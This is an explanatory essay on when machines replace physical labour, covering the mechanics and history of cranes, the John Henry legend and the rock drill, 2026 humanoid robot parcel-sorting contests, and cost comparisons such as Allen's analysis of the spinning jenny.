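# When Machines Beat People at Physical Work: What Cranes, Steam Drills and Robots Show About Replacing Labour

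## Cranes and muscle power: how machines came to exceed human strength

Greek builders were using cranes by about 515 BC, and the ports of northern Europe had them by the thirteenth century. Throughout that time, cranes have lifted weights that no person could. The tower crane most common on building sites lifts 12 to 20 tonnes, according to Low-tech Magazine's *The Sky is the Limit* (2010), a history of human-powered lifting. The most powerful mobile crane in IEEE Spectrum's *Cranes Lift More Than Their Weight*, a Liebherr model from 2014, lifts 1,200 tonnes. Construction firms and port operators still hire people, and much of their work is physical.

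Like cranes, powered machines for digging, hauling, threshing and drilling rock have outdone human muscle (John Henry, the railwayman of American legend, raced a steam drill). People kept their work in some of these trades and lost it in others, so we can't tell whether people will lose their work just because a machine does it better.

Economists distinguish between tasks, jobs and occupations. A *task* is one piece of work, such as drilling a hole or hooking a beam onto a crane. A *job* is the bundle of tasks that an employer pays one worker to do. An *occupation* is a class of similar jobs, such as crane driver or bricklayer. A crane outdoes a labourer at one task, but the job the labourer could lose usually includes other tasks.

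### Force, energy and control

A person hauling a stone up a wall by hand supplies force by pulling on the rope, energy by keeping up that pull over a distance, and control by choosing where the stone goes, starting and stopping it, and correcting it when it swings. On building sites and docks, machines began to multiply force more than two thousand years before they began to supply the energy, and people still do most of the controlling.

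Force is the easy one, because it takes no engine. Tie a rope to a beam, run it down round a pulley on the load and back up to the beam. Two lengths of rope now hold the load, and each carries half of it. To raise the load by one metre, both lengths have to shorten by a metre, so the person pulling takes in two metres of rope. With five lengths the pull falls to a fifth and the rope to take in rises to five metres. Friction aside, the rule is:

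effort × distance the effort moves = load × distance the load rises

Engineers call the ratio of load to effort the *mechanical advantage*. A winch follows the same rule. If its axle has a radius of 5 cm and the worker turns it with bars 30 cm long, the worker's hands travel six times as far as the rope, and the rope pulls six times as hard as the hands do. A winch hauling on a five-pulley block has a mechanical advantage of 6 × 5 = 30. In 1849 the engineer Joseph Glynn, in *Rudimentary Treatise on the Construction of Cranes*, stated the rule as "speed is lost in proportion to power gained", and complained that inventors kept wasting money on machines that ignored it.

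Low-tech Magazine estimates that the Egyptians would have needed 30 to 60 men to drag a 1,500 kg block up a ramp. A crane with a mechanical advantage of 30 lets one man hold the same block by pushing on the winch bars with the force needed to hold up 50 kg. To raise it 10 metres, however, his hands must travel 300 metres and the winch must take in 50 metres of rope. Lifting the block takes 1,500 × 9.81 × 10, or about 147,000 joules, and the man's pushing supplies 50 × 9.81 × 300, which is the same amount. The crane lets one man do the work of a gang, but he uses as much energy as the gang would in a straight lift.

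How long he takes depends on his power, the energy he can deliver each second, measured in watts. Glynn distrusted the figures in most books because they came from short trials in which men were trying especially hard. He had put up many cranes himself, and he advised builders to count on no more than 15 pounds of force (about 7 kg) from a man working constantly at a crane handle moving 220 feet a minute. That is a tenth of a horsepower, or about 75 watts, which is what an old incandescent light bulb uses.

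People can produce far more power in short bursts. Glynn reprinted the trials of another engineer, Joshua Field, who timed strong men as they used an ordinary crane with a mechanical advantage of 105 to raise different loads through 16½ feet. One man raised 1,050 pounds "easily" in a minute and a half. The best performance, 3,675 pounds in 132 seconds, took "the utmost difficulty", and after raising that load or the next heaviest, 3,150 pounds, the men had no strength left to lower it. The table converts these results to watts but leaves out friction in the crane. Counting it would raise the figures somewhat.

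| Source of power | Watts | Kept up for |
|---|---|---|
| Labourer at a crane handle | 75 | a working day |
| Strong man, easy lift | 260 | 90 seconds |
| Strong man, best lift | 620 | 132 seconds |
| Horse | 750 | eight hours |
| Steam engine at a colliery, 1840s | 149,000 | ten hours |

Glynn designed the engine to wind coal up a 220-yard shaft near Nottingham. It was rated at 200 horsepower, as much as 2,000 labourers turning handles at once. The man with the 1,500 kg block, working at his all-day rate, needs 33 minutes to raise it, while the engine delivers the same energy in one second.

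### Greek and Roman cranes

Before they had cranes, builders dragged heavy stone up ramps. Egyptian crews piled earth and mud-brick against the rising wall, hauled the blocks up on rollers and levered them into place. Like a crane, a ramp multiplies force. On a slope of 1 in 8, the crew pulls with roughly an eighth of the weight over eight times the distance. The method has no fixed weight limit, since a foreman can always put more men on the ropes.

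Coulton (1974), in *Lifting in Early Greek Architecture*, dated the arrival of the crane from the holes that masons cut in their stones. Lifting tongs and the lewis iron, a metal key that grips inside a slot in the top of a block, need holes placed around the block's centre of gravity, and such holes first appear in Greek buildings of about 515 BC. According to Cambridge University Press' *How they did it*, the architectural historian Alessandro Pierattini thinks builders used a simple lifting frame between 700 and 650 BC, based on grooves in the 200 to 400 kg temple blocks at Isthmia and Corinth. He thinks they added winches around 600 BC, and he keeps Coulton's date for the full crane.

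Cranes replaced ramps in Greek building even though early cranes could not lift the heaviest blocks that ramps had been used to set. Coulton calculated that an early crane could lift at most 6 tonnes before friction, because four men at a winch apply about 100 kg of force, which the winch multiplies by 10 and the pulleys by 6. Greek builders using ramps in the sixth century BC set at least thirteen blocks of more than 20 tonnes, but fifth-century builders using cranes set none that heavy. They made the main beams of the Parthenon three blocks thick, at a little over 9 tonnes a block, although two thicker blocks would have been enough.

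The crane's advantage over the ramp was that it needed fewer workers. A ramp takes a crowd to build and use, and nearly as much work again to clear away, while a few skilled men could run a hoist and then carry it to the next site. Coulton attributes the change to Greek cities by then finding it hard to gather many unskilled labourers for a short time, and easier to employ a few professionals steadily. This is an inference, but it fits well with the drop in block sizes at just this date. The crane therefore first changed employment on building sites when it lifted less than the method it replaced.

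The crane multiplied the force that men could apply, but they still supplied all the energy. They also supplied nearly all the control, because a Greek crane could lift a block but hardly move it sideways. Crews raised each stone at the middle of the wall, rolled it along the course towards one end, and levered it tight against its neighbour.

Roman engineers enlarged the design. In *On Architecture*, the architect Vitruvius described a three-pulley crane (the trispast) and a five-pulley one (the pentaspast), with workmen using bars to turn a windlass. For colossal loads he recommended a large drum on the axle, with men treading inside it. He also described the polyspast, in which three rows of men hauled directly on three ropes, and warned that only experts could work it. Coulton thinks Vitruvius gave this warning because, without a winch, the men had no easy way to lower a load gently or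 to stop it if they stumbled.

The popular figures for how much such cranes lifted are less certain than they seem. A relief from the tomb of the Haterii family in Rome shows a treadwheel crane with seven men in the wheel. If each man pushes with 50 kg of force, and the wheel multiplies that force by 12 and the pulleys by another 5, the crane could lift 21 tonnes before friction. Coulton thought that a larger wheel and more men could make up for the loss to friction. IEEE Spectrum gives 1 to 5 tonnes for most Roman and medieval cranes, which is probably closer to what people lifted on an ordinary day.

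To lift much heavier loads, engineers combined machines, and coordinating them became the hard part. In 1586 Domenico Fontana raised a 344-ton obelisk in front of St Peter's in Rome using 40 capstans (upright winches that men or animals walk round), 800 men and 140 horses. The lift itself took 13 hours and 52 minutes. A trumpet signalled the crews to turn the capstans, and a bell signalled them to stop. The authorities forbade spectators to make a sound, on pain of death, so that the crews could hear the signals.

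### Men in wheels

Large cranes mostly disappeared from Europe after the western Roman Empire fell. The treadwheel crane reappeared in France in the thirteenth century and in England in the fourteenth, and cathedral builders relied on it. One stood on top of Cologne Cathedral from 1400 to 1842.

The wheel was usually 4 to 5 metres across and shared an axle with the rope drum. Men turned it by walking inside it. A wheel radius of 213 cm and a drum radius of 15 cm give a mechanical advantage of 14, which a five-pulley block raises to 70. Low-tech Magazine calculates that one man pushing with 50 kg of force could therefore lift 3.5 tonnes. Four men in two wheels could lift 14 tonnes, or about 11 after friction.

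These calculations cover only force, and taking power into account lowers the estimates somewhat. Low-tech Magazine elsewhere assumes a walking pace of 5 km an hour. A man pushing with 50 kg of force at that pace would be working at about 680 watts, more than the best two-minute effort in Field's trials. Over a working day he could push hard or walk briskly, but not both. At ports, where speed mattered more than weight, builders added people by making cranes with two wheels, and by the 1850s in London three or four men worked in each.

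The treadwheel improved on the winch because legs and body weight supply more power than arms. It also created an odd job in which a man provided energy and little else. A crane master outside gave the orders and steered the load with a small rope, and masons or dockers did the rest of the work.

Lowering a load was dangerous. Glynn remembered the walking cranes on the quay at Newcastle from his school days. The men walked backwards to lower goods, and sometimes the descending weight overpowered them, so the builders hung a pole from the axle for them to grab before the wheel spun them round. The treadwheel crane at Harwich had no brake either. Its crew kept a piece of wood handy to jam the wheels, according to the local history site Harwich & Dovercourt.

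### Steam, water and electricity

Iron gears brought hand-powered lifting close to its limit. William Fairbairn, who patented a new type of dock crane in 1850, built one at Keyham that could lift 60 tons to a height of 60 feet (18 metres). Its gears multiplied the force on the handles by 158 and its pulleys multiplied it again by 4, for a total of 632. Four men could hold the full load with about 24 kg of force each. That is reasonable for a short, slow heave, but it is more than three times what Glynn would ask of a man all day. Gears reduce the force needed, but not the energy. At 75 watts each, Fairbairn's four men would need nearly ten hours to lift 60 tons to full height. Glynn's colliery engine had enough power to do it in a little over a minute.

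Low-tech Magazine maintains that fuel-powered cranes have added only speed. That is mechanically correct, since gears can supply any force, but speed is a very large gain. The magazine dates the steam crane to 1851, but Glynn's 1849 treatise already has headings for a steam crane and a "water crane". In the 1840s William Armstrong built a hydraulic crane on the Newcastle quayside that ran on the pressure in the town's water mains. Water pushed a ram along a cylinder, the ram pulled the chain, and a man at a valve controlled how much water went in. Later builders turned to diesel engines and electric motors.

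Steam replaced human muscle as the crane's source of energy, and the crane master's job passed to a driver at the controls. Vitruvius had divided devices into machines, which need many workmen, and engines, which do their work at "the intelligent touch of a single workman". Steam made the crane an engine in his sense, but lifting a load still takes workers on the ground. They choose the chains, hook on the load, signal to the driver, guide the beam into its seat and bolt it down. Someone also has to put up the crane and make sure the soil will bear it.

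This kind of change is *mechanisation*, in which powered machinery replaces muscle, often with a person still guiding it. *Automation* goes further by having a machine do a task that labour did before, including the guiding. For most of their history, cranes have been an example of mechanisation. Modern cranes also have some automation, such as electronic controls that limit how sharply the hoist can start, so the load swings less and the driver has less to correct.

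Cranes are part of a much longer pattern. The economist J. Bradford DeLong observed in a short 2019 essay, *Robo-apocalypse?*, that over 6,000 years people have handed the moving of objects first to draught animals and then to machines. Over the same period, jobs feeding machines, guiding them and keeping their accounts became far more common, and wages grew enormously. DeLong added that machines have since become better than people at much of the feeding and guiding too, and he linked this to manufacturing's shrinking share of employment in rich countries. Crane drivers kept their jobs because the machines of the time were bad at control.

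### From a better machine to a replaced worker

A producer has an *absolute advantage* over another at a task when it can do the task in fewer hours. A powered crane and its driver clearly have an absolute advantage over a gang of labourers. The effect on the labourers is much less obvious, and Glynn gave two answers in the same preface. Cranes, he wrote, "lessen labour without superseding it". Two pages later, he blamed part of the growing concentration of wealth in a few hands on machines replacing labour and skilled workmen.

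Both can be true, because a better machine puts a worker out of work only if all four of the following conditions hold, and any of them can fail.

1. **The machine is worth buying.** It has to save its owner more than it costs to buy, fuel and repair. Steam cranes were on the market by the middle of the nineteenth century, yet a book on crane technology from 1904 still gave half its pages to hand-worked ones. The Harwich treadwheel, which had cost £392 to build, served the docks for 260 years and was still at work in the First World War. Price can keep a bad method going as well. Glynn reported that mine owners in 1849 held on to the hand capstan, which sometimes spun out of control and threw men off with broken limbs, chiefly because it was cheap.

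2. **The machine takes enough of the job.** The man in the treadwheel supplied energy, and an engine supplies energy, so his whole job went. A mason on the same site also lifted stones, but he cut them and set them too, and a better crane left him with more stones to set.

3. **The trade does not grow enough to make up for it.** Cheaper lifting makes buildings, coal and cargo cheaper, and people may buy more of them. Glynn's colliery engine replaced a great deal of winding by horses and men. It also raised 3,000 tons or more in a 50-hour week from a newly sunk pit, and in the 1840s men with picks had to cut every ton of it. In other trades growth fell short, as it eventually did for dockworkers once shippers packed cargo in containers.

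4. **No other work takes up the worker.** Armstrong's works at Newcastle employed 300 people in 1850 and almost 4,000 by the early 1860s, many of them building hydraulic cranes and similar machinery. Some of that was new work that the machines themselves had created. It did not necessarily go to the men who had walked in the wheels, who may have lacked the skills for it or lived in another town. Horses, which had turned the winding gear at the pithead until steam engines replaced them, in the end had almost nowhere else to go.

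## Contests between people and machines, from the steam drill to the robots of 2026

All four of those conditions assume that the machine does the task better. When a machine is new, nobody can be sure of that, and an obvious way to find out is to race it against a good worker. In the best-known race, John Henry, a Black railway worker in the American South, drilled faster with a hammer than a steam drill did, and then died. In 2026 the robot maker Figure AI raced its robots against one of its interns at sorting parcels. The intern also won, though the work was hard on his hands.

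The result of a race between a person and a machine can be a poor forecast of who will keep the job, though people tend to read it as one. Machine drills took over all but the smallest mines of the American West between the 1870s and the 1900s, yet as late as 1901 the best hand drillers thought they might still beat a machine in a short race.

### John Henry and his historians

In the ballad of John Henry, a company brings in a steam drill to replace the men who hammer holes in rock. Henry swears he will die with his hammer in his hand before he lets the machine beat him. In one version he drills fourteen feet while the machine drills nine, and then he lays down his hammer and dies.

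John Henry's job was a real one in the tunnels of about 1870, where crews broke rock by blasting. They drilled narrow holes in the rock face, packed them with explosive, set it off, cleared the rubble and started again. Drilling by hand took two men. The steel driver swung a sledgehammer, which weighed nine pounds according to the National Park Service's *John Henry and the Coming of the Railroad*. The shaker held the steel, a long bar with a cutting edge at the tip, and after each blow he turned it a little and shook off the dust. Turning it kept the edge from dropping back into the groove it had just cut and jamming. The shaker's job took some nerve. In the verse that the West Virginia Encyclopedia quotes, John Henry advises his shaker to pray, because if the hammer misses the steel there will be a burial tomorrow.

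Scott Nelson, a historian at the College of William and Mary, thinks men could beat steam drills because of the shaker. In W&M News' *Q&A with Nelson* (2006), he explained that the shaker rocked the steel from side to side and rolled it between blows to make it bite, and that steam drills could not match this. The steel driver used a hammer song to tell the shaker which way to move the steel. Gangs sang these songs slowly to stop anyone from working himself to death.

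It is uncertain whether John Henry's race against the steam drill happened. In 1927 the sociologist Guy Johnson looked for witnesses at Big Bend Tunnel in West Virginia, which the Chesapeake and Ohio Railway dug between 1870 and 1872 and which some versions of the song name. He found one man who said he had seen the race, Neal Miller, who had come to the tunnel at 17 to carry water and drills for the steel drivers. Miller said that the agent of a steam-drill company brought a machine to the tunnel, and the bosses tested how practical it was over a day and part of the next. By his account, John Henry won but would not rest enough, and he took sick and died soon afterwards. Johnson sketched the drill as Miller described it and later found that the sketch matched pictures of early steam drills.

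Miller was recalling something from more than fifty years before. The railway's chief engineer, C. W. Johns, wrote to Johnson that "no steam drills were ever used in this tunnel", but he had no records to prove it and believed a fire had destroyed them. Johnson decided that one could argue either way. The folklorist Brett Williams, who wrote the West Virginia Encyclopedia's entry, supports the story. Williams thinks the contractor at Big Bend probably hoped to replace his steel drivers with a Burleigh drill, and may have staged a test and lost it to a man like John Henry. According to the West Virginia Division of Culture and History, most of the fellow workers whom researchers traced believed that John Henry died in a rock slide or of a fever, not from the race.

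Nelson started with the last verse, in which people take John Henry's body to "the White House" and bury him in the sand beside a railway. Washington's White House has neither sand nor trains, and Nelson says that people did not commonly use the name for the president's home until 1901. He noticed a white building, sandy ground and a railway line in an old photograph of the Virginia Penitentiary that he happened to have on his computer screen. In the prison's records he found a young convict listed as John William Henry, whom the prison had leased out to work on the railway. He then found the tunnel contractors' papers in an archive in Cleveland. The papers showed that steam drills and leased convicts had worked side by side at the Lewis Tunnel in Virginia, about forty miles from Big Bend.

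In Nelson's version, the railway took on convicts and steam drills together and drove both hard, without any proud challenge. It had to finish its tunnels by 1872 to secure the rights to the whole route from Richmond to the Ohio River. Nelson says nearly all the men died of silicosis, a lung disease caused by breathing rock dust, within five or six years.

In *Dr. Garst Responds to Dr. Nelson's new book*, John Garst, a chemist at the University of Georgia who had studied the ballad for years, disputes nearly every step of Nelson's argument. John Henry was a common pair of first names, so finding one among more than two hundred convicts is weak evidence. Nothing identifies this convict as a steel driver, and he stood only 5 feet 1¼ inches tall. No version of the song mentions the Lewis Tunnel. Nelson had argued that the contractors sent dead convicts back to the prison because the lease charged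 them $100 for every man they failed to return, but the lease referred to the "safe return" of prisoners, which is unlikely to have covered corpses.

Garst's candidate is John Henry Dabney, a former slave from Mississippi who he believes raced a steam drill outside Oak Tunnel in Alabama on 20 September 1887. Dabney's boss, the chief engineer of the line, had made a bet with a drill salesman. Garst relies on a strong local tradition and on testimony that Johnson and another researcher collected decades later, above all from C. C. Spencer, who said he had watched the race and John Henry's death. In History News Network's *On the Trail of the Real John Henry*, Nelson answers that Garst has found no steam drill at the Alabama site and no record that Dabney ever worked there. He also says that John Henry was a rare name, held by fewer than twenty black men in the South in the 1870 census. But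 he counts only men with the surname Henry, and Garst argues that Henry may have been a middle name.

Garst put the odds at 90% for Alabama, 2% for the Lewis Tunnel, 1% for Big Bend and 7% for somewhere else or nowhere. Ninety per cent is far too high for a case that rests on a few old men's memories. Nelson has much better documents, but they show only where the race could have happened. Nobody has produced a written record from the time of a race at any of the three tunnels.

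Tunnellers usually drilled horizontal holes to drive a *heading*, a passage at the top of the tunnel, and then drilled straight down to remove the *bench*, the rock left underneath. Garst cites testimony that the steam drills at the Lewis Tunnel could work only on the bench. If he is right, men and machines worked near each other without competing, because each drilled the holes the other was worse at.

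### How the drill won

The date of the race also matters, because in 1870 John Henry would have faced a drill that was only just becoming reliable, while by 1887 the big western mines had used such drills for more than ten years. The journalist Chaky traces this development in *John Henry v. Charles Burleigh's Drill*, mostly at the nearly five-mile railway tunnel through Hoosac Mountain in Massachusetts.

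A percussive drill does the work of the two men. A piston repeatedly drives the steel against the rock, replacing the hammer, and a mechanism turns the steel between blows, replacing the shaker. Jonathan Couch's machine threw the steel at the rock face like a spear. Joseph Fowle's fixed it to the piston rod, so that it moved back and forth with the piston. The tunnel's engineers tried both machines, which were constantly in repair. The state tried modified versions by other inventors in 1864 and 1865, with the same result. A drill by Brooks, Gates and Burleigh, tried in June 1866, also spent most of its time in the repair shop. Chaky judges that up to this point machines had not outdone even hand drilling. They ran so little that their cutting speed made no difference.

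Charles Burleigh, a machinist who had helped build the first two drills, then bought Fowle's patent for $10,000 and started again. He attached the steel directly to a piston rod that rotated as it struck, so one moving part did the work of both men. Steam had failed in practical use in the tunnel, so his winning "steam drill" ran on compressed air, and a steam engine outside drove the compressor. Engineers began testing it in the tunnel on 1 November 1866, and the chief engineer told the legislature it was the most promising they had seen.

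By 1870 Walter Shanly, the contractor for the Hoosac Tunnel, reckoned that drilling by hand would have cost three times as much as drilling by machine and taken at least twelve years. He had reason to defend the machines, since his firm had bought sixty at $625 each and another sixteen from the state, and he was comparing a cost he had paid with one he could only guess at. Still, unlike the result of a race, his estimate was based on a period of ordinary work with ordinary crews, including breakdowns and repairs. He went on using the drills until the tunnel was finished.

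At Georgetown, Colorado, a company used Burleigh drills to drive a tunnel to several veins of ore. Rossiter Raymond, the US commissioner of mining statistics, recorded an average advance of 40 feet a month, and up to 60 feet in hard rock. He estimated that this was at least four times the rate of hand labour. The average cost was $62 a foot, which he thought was much less than by hand. To fit the machines in, the company had to enlarge the tunnel to eight feet high and nine wide, and lay a double track of iron rails as it went. Two shifts of four men worked inside. A race outside the tunnel mouth would not have included the extra digging, the track or the men on the machine.

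The newspaper reports Chaky quotes allow a rough comparison of how fast the drills cut, while they were cutting, with the speed of the best hand drillers on record. Those drillers were Walter Bradshaw and Joe Freethy of Butte, Montana, who won the 1901 world championship for two-man teams.

| Who drilled | Depth | Time | Inches a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradshaw and Freethy, by hand, 1901 | 55 inches | 15 minutes | 3.7 |
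| Burleigh drill, Nevada mine, 1874 | 72 inches | 20 minutes | 3.6 |
| Ingersoll drill, California tunnel, 1874 | 144 inches | 8-hour shift | 0.3 |

The rocks were different, and perhaps the widths of the holes, so the first two rows show only that two champions could drill about as fast as an early Burleigh that was running well. The third row is the average for each of two drills that a mining company had installed a couple of weeks before, run by a crew still learning to use them. At the Burleigh's speed, each would have finished its share of the shift's drilling in 40 minutes. Most of the other seven hours and twenty minutes presumably went on moving and fixing the machines, changing steels, blasting, clearing rock and dealing with problems. Average speed over a shift can be a tenth of the speed in a race.

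The same is true of people, as the crane trials that Glynn reprinted had shown. Years after his championship, Bradshaw said that he and Freethy might have beaten a hard-rock drill over fifteen minutes, but not over anything longer, because the machine could drill day and night without tiring.

He said this about a race that never took place. A salesman had challenged the pair to a contest with his coal-drilling machine, but withdrew when he saw the block of rock they proposed to use. Whoever sets the conditions of a contest can strongly influence the result, and the hand drillers knew it. In 1872 a Nevada miner named John Baker used the local newspaper to challenge the Burleigh drill to a $100 contest, drilling a hole three and a half feet deep in the hottest part of the mine. Nobody seems to have accepted. The mine owners had little to gain from the race, and within two years they were installing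 the drills.

By 1880 census takers had counted 250 machine drills at 65 deep mines across the West, and in 1892 the Anaconda mine in Butte had 138. Hand drilling survived in the smallest mines and in contests on the Fourth of July and Miners' Union Day. Some of those contests came to include machine drills, and men practised for them, so skill with the machine also became something to show off. But at the California tunnel in the table, the manager complained that some workers did not want the machine to replace hand drills, and according to a letter in the local paper, he was ready to dismiss some of the company's old and trusted men over it.

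The drill did worse harm to miners' lungs. Owners had told miners that the new machines would make them safer, since the compressed air that drove the drills also ventilated the mine, and some owners then used this as an excuse not to install proper ventilation. But machine drills throw up far more fine dust than hammers do, and hard-rock dust is sharp. Miners began to die young, in large numbers, of what they called miner's consumption, and they called the drills widowmakers. Blasting makes dust too, and silicosis was common among the men who built the railway line through West Virginia, which the National Park Service describes as the product of hand labour.

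In 1899 John George Leyner patented a drill in which the piston no longer carried the steel but hammered on the end of it, much as the steel driver had. The drill also blew air through a channel in the steel to clear the hole, which had been one of the shaker's duties. This blew so much dust into the miners' faces that they refused to use the drill. Leyner replaced the air with water, which keeps the dust down, but by then the mine operators had lost faith in him, and the larger firm Ingersoll-Rand ended up with his patents. The men at the Lewis Tunnel had drilled dry, though Nelson points out that anyone who drills concrete knows to wet it.

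### Robots against people in 2026

The contests of 2026 involved humanoid robots, which have two legs, two arms and roughly human proportions. Several were foot races. At the Beijing half-marathon, a robot finished in 50:26, nearly seven minutes faster than the human record of 57:20. A robot also ran 100 metres in 9.39 seconds, and a later run took 8.86, both faster than Usain Bolt's human record of 9.58.

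These are remarkable feats of engineering, particularly of balance, but they are weak evidence about work, partly because hardly anyone is paid to run. A motorcycle could beat any runner more than a century ago. The robots did it on legs, which would be useful on stairs or rough ground, but the races were not meant to test that.

The other reason is how people judge bodies like their own. In *The skeptic's guide to humanoid robots going viral on the Internet* (Ars Technica, 2026), Jonathan Hurst, a cofounder of Agility Robotics, which makes the warehouse robot Digit, says that a robot arm doing a dance move merely looks cool, while a humanoid doing the same move leads viewers to assume too much. His argument also applies to sprinting. A man who can run 100 metres in under ten seconds can also pick up a box, open a door and notice that a parcel is leaking. Engineers have to build each of these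 abilities into a robot, and a fast sprint is no evidence that they have built the others.

At a technology conference in Lisbon, Tye Brady, Amazon's chief roboticist, made a related complaint about breakdancing humanoids. According to AFP's *Amazon robotics lead casts doubt on eye-catching humanoids*, he argued that designers should start with the problem, work out what function would solve it, and only then choose a form, rather than start with a human shape. Amazon already uses more than a million robots, including arms that pick and sort items. Brady is hardly neutral, since Amazon has invested heavily in other kinds of robot, but he was also describing how a buyer thinks.

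Speed on two legs may even count against a robot in a workplace. A roboticist interviewed in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* explained that a walking robot that starts to fall has to swing a leg out very fast to catch itself, and that the energy this takes makes it dangerous to be near. He would rather put arms and a head on a wheeled base. He was far more impressed by robots' progress with their hands, such as judging how hard a knife is pressing on bread by watching the bread give way.

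Figure AI's contest was much closer to a job. On 13 May 2026 the Californian company began livestreaming its Figure 03 robots handling small parcels. A robot had to find the barcode on a box or padded envelope, pick the parcel up, and put it on a conveyor belt with the barcode facing down. The chief executive, Brett Adcock, whose previous demonstration had lasted one hour, had planned an eight-hour stream and warned that something would probably break. The robots kept working, so he let the stream continue, and on 17 May he announced a ten-hour match between a robot and a human.

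The human was Aimé Gérard, an intern at Figure. Ars Technica's *The Internet can't stop watching Figure AI's humanoid robots handling packages* describes him as quick and precise, and the robots as slower, methodical and sometimes wasting time on parcels they failed to grip. He got the meal and rest breaks that Californian law requires. Around the fifth hour a robot took the lead while he was in the bathroom, but he won it back, according to ProPakistani's *Human Intern Beats Humanoid Robot at Its Own Game* (2026). Gérard finished with 12,924 parcels and the robots with 12,732, according to Adcock's own post on X, reproduced in ForkLog's *Figure AI's Robots Defeated by Human in Parcel Sorting Contest* (2026). Gérard had blisters and said his left forearm was more or less broken. Adcock wrote that this was the last time a human would ever win.

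Gérard won by 192 parcels, or 1.5%. The robots would have needed about nine more minutes to make that up, so one more long break could have lost him the match. But the speeds that Adcock published, 2.79 seconds a parcel for Gérard and 2.83 for the robots, are the ten hours divided by each score, so they count Gérard's breaks as working time. If his breaks totalled an hour, he placed a parcel every 2.5 seconds while at the belt, more than 10% faster than the robots. Gérard was an intern with a worldwide audience, and an ordinary warehouse worker on a normal shift would no doubt be slower.

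Figure chose the task, supplied both contestants, kept the score and announced it. The conditions therefore suited the robots, which had been doing this one task for four days, but that is no reason to disbelieve the result, which went against the company. Jesse Coors-Blankenship, an investor, told Business Insider that the belt was a large loop on which the same parcels kept coming round, so he saw it as a test of reliability more than of speed. Humanoid Guide's *Figure AI humanoids demonstrate 24-hour sorting in livestream* summarises his remarks and those of Ayanna Howard, a roboticist and the dean of engineering at Ohio State University. In the earlier part of the stream, Howard saw robots put parcels down with the barcode the wrong way up and knock one off the belt. She found the long run impressive but thought the machines were still more of a "science project" than something ready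 for a real logistics centre.

Mistakes like these could matter more than a 1.5% difference in speed. If a barcode faces the wrong way, someone further down the line may have to find the parcel and turn it over. Adcock's post included no error count for either side. One viewer, writing in the online thread *Figure 03 8 hour shift livestream (sorting packages)*, thought the robots were nearly perfect with soft envelopes but noticed many boxes with the label facing sideways.

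The robots of 2026 were much more reliable than the early rock drills. Human Progress' *Humanoid Robots Process 250k Packages Without Failure* reports that they ran for 200 hours and handled nearly 250,000 parcels without a hardware failure. They averaged 2.9 seconds a parcel, almost their speed in the match. The French journalist Imperatrice (2026) concluded from this endurance, in *C'est la dernière fois qu'un humain gagnera*, that total defeat for the human was only a matter of time, much as Bradshaw had said of the rock drill. Imperatrice is probably right about this task.

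But the robots took turns. A robot with a low battery or a fault could call another to take its place, and one that got stuck could reset itself. "Without failure" therefore meant that the work at the belt did not stop, though no single robot worked for 200 hours. Figure expected each to last three or four hours on a charge. The viewer in the online thread saw them change over every hour and guessed that they needed to cool down as well as recharge. He concluded that it took three robots to keep one place at the belt filled.

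At the speed of the match, the robots would place about 30,500 parcels in 24 hours. Matching that would take about three people on eight-hour shifts, each placing a little over 10,000 parcels. They would have to work at about Gérard's average speed, which few could keep up for a week. So even if Adcock is right that no human will win again, a warehouse that bought the robots would, for now, be replacing about three workers with about three machines. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what a robot costs, how long it lasts and who looks after it.

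Those three workers would also have done other work. Howard pointed out that putting parcels on a belt is one small part of sorting them. Workers at a logistics centre also have to deal with torn packaging, missing labels, blocked belts and parcels too large or too limp for the usual grip. Gérard did not have to do any of that during his ten hours either. When someone at an event in San Francisco asked Hurst about the livestream, he answered, "Congratulations. We did that two years ago." He meant that Digit robots were already working for paying customers, including Amazon and the logistics company GXO.

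## When a stronger machine is worth buying

The contractor at the Hoosac Tunnel kept his rock drills because he reckoned that hand drilling would have cost three times as much. A warehouse manager choosing between Figure's robots and three workers would make the same kind of comparison, parcel by parcel. If the product is equally good either way, a firm saves money by switching when:

machine's cost per hour ÷ machine's output per hour < wage per hour ÷ worker's output per hour

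The machine's hourly cost includes rental, energy, repairs and the pay of any operators. The wage includes the employer's other costs for an hour of work, such as insurance.

Suppose a worker moves 100 boxes an hour for $20, which is 20 cents a box. A machine moves 200 boxes an hour but costs $60, which is 30 cents a box. The machine is twice as fast but costs three times as much, so the firm doesn't buy it. If the wage rises to $30 and the machine's speed and cost stay the same, both methods cost 30 cents a box. At $35, the worker's boxes cost 35 cents each, and the firm buys the machine.

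The calculation changes if the machine needs an operator. Suppose $20 of the machine's $60 hourly cost was the operator's wage, and the operator gets the same rise as everyone else. At a wage of $35, the machine costs $75 an hour, or 37.5 cents a box, which is still more than manual labour costs. The machine becomes cheaper only when the wage passes $40.

When a firm owns its machine, the rental cost is the interest it could have earned on the money plus the value the machine loses through wear. At 5% interest and 15% wear a year, a $100,000 machine costs $20,000 a year. That is $10 an hour if the machine works 2,000 hours a year and $4 an hour if it works 5,000. The same machine can therefore be worth buying for a firm that runs it day and night but not for one that runs it only on weekday mornings.

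### The spinning jenny in England and France

A woman at a spinning wheel made one thread at a time. In the 1760s James Hargreaves, a Lancashire weaver, built the spinning jenny, a frame on which one wheel turned a whole row of spindles while a sliding bar drew out all the threads together. The cottage version soon had 24 spindles, but in *The Industrial Revolution in Miniature* (2007) the economic historian Robert Allen estimated from spinners' earnings that it only roughly tripled a spinner's output.

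The jenny was also far more expensive than a spinning wheel. A wheel rarely cost more than a shilling, while Allen estimated that a 24-spindle jenny cost about 70 shillings. By his figures, a jenny cost an English spinner 134 days' pay and a French spinner 311, because wages were lower in France and jennies cost more there.

Allen then worked out the yearly return on buying one. The return is the value of *r* that makes the savings over the jenny's ten-year life worth exactly its price:

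price = sum over years 1 to 10 of (daily wage × days saved − repairs) ÷ (1 + *r*)^year

Most spinners worked part-time, so he assumed a woman who put in the equivalent of 100 full days a year. With a jenny she could make the same yarn in 33 days. In England the 67 days she saved were worth 417 pence a year. After 84 pence for repairs, that left 333 pence a year on a machine that cost 840 pence, a return of 38%. In France she saved 600 sous and repairs cost 280, which left 320 sous a year on a machine that cost 2,800 sous, a return of 2.5%. Other investments paid about 15%, so the jenny was a very good purchase in England and a poor one in France. For India he calculated a return of −5.2%, though he had to estimate the price of a jenny there from the general cost of capital goods.

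By 1788 British spinners reportedly had 20,070 jennies, while the French had about 900 in 1790, nearly all in factories with state aid. Ignorance cannot explain the gap, because the French government's inspector of manufactures had sent his son to Lancashire for a jenny in 1771, and officials tried hard to popularise it.

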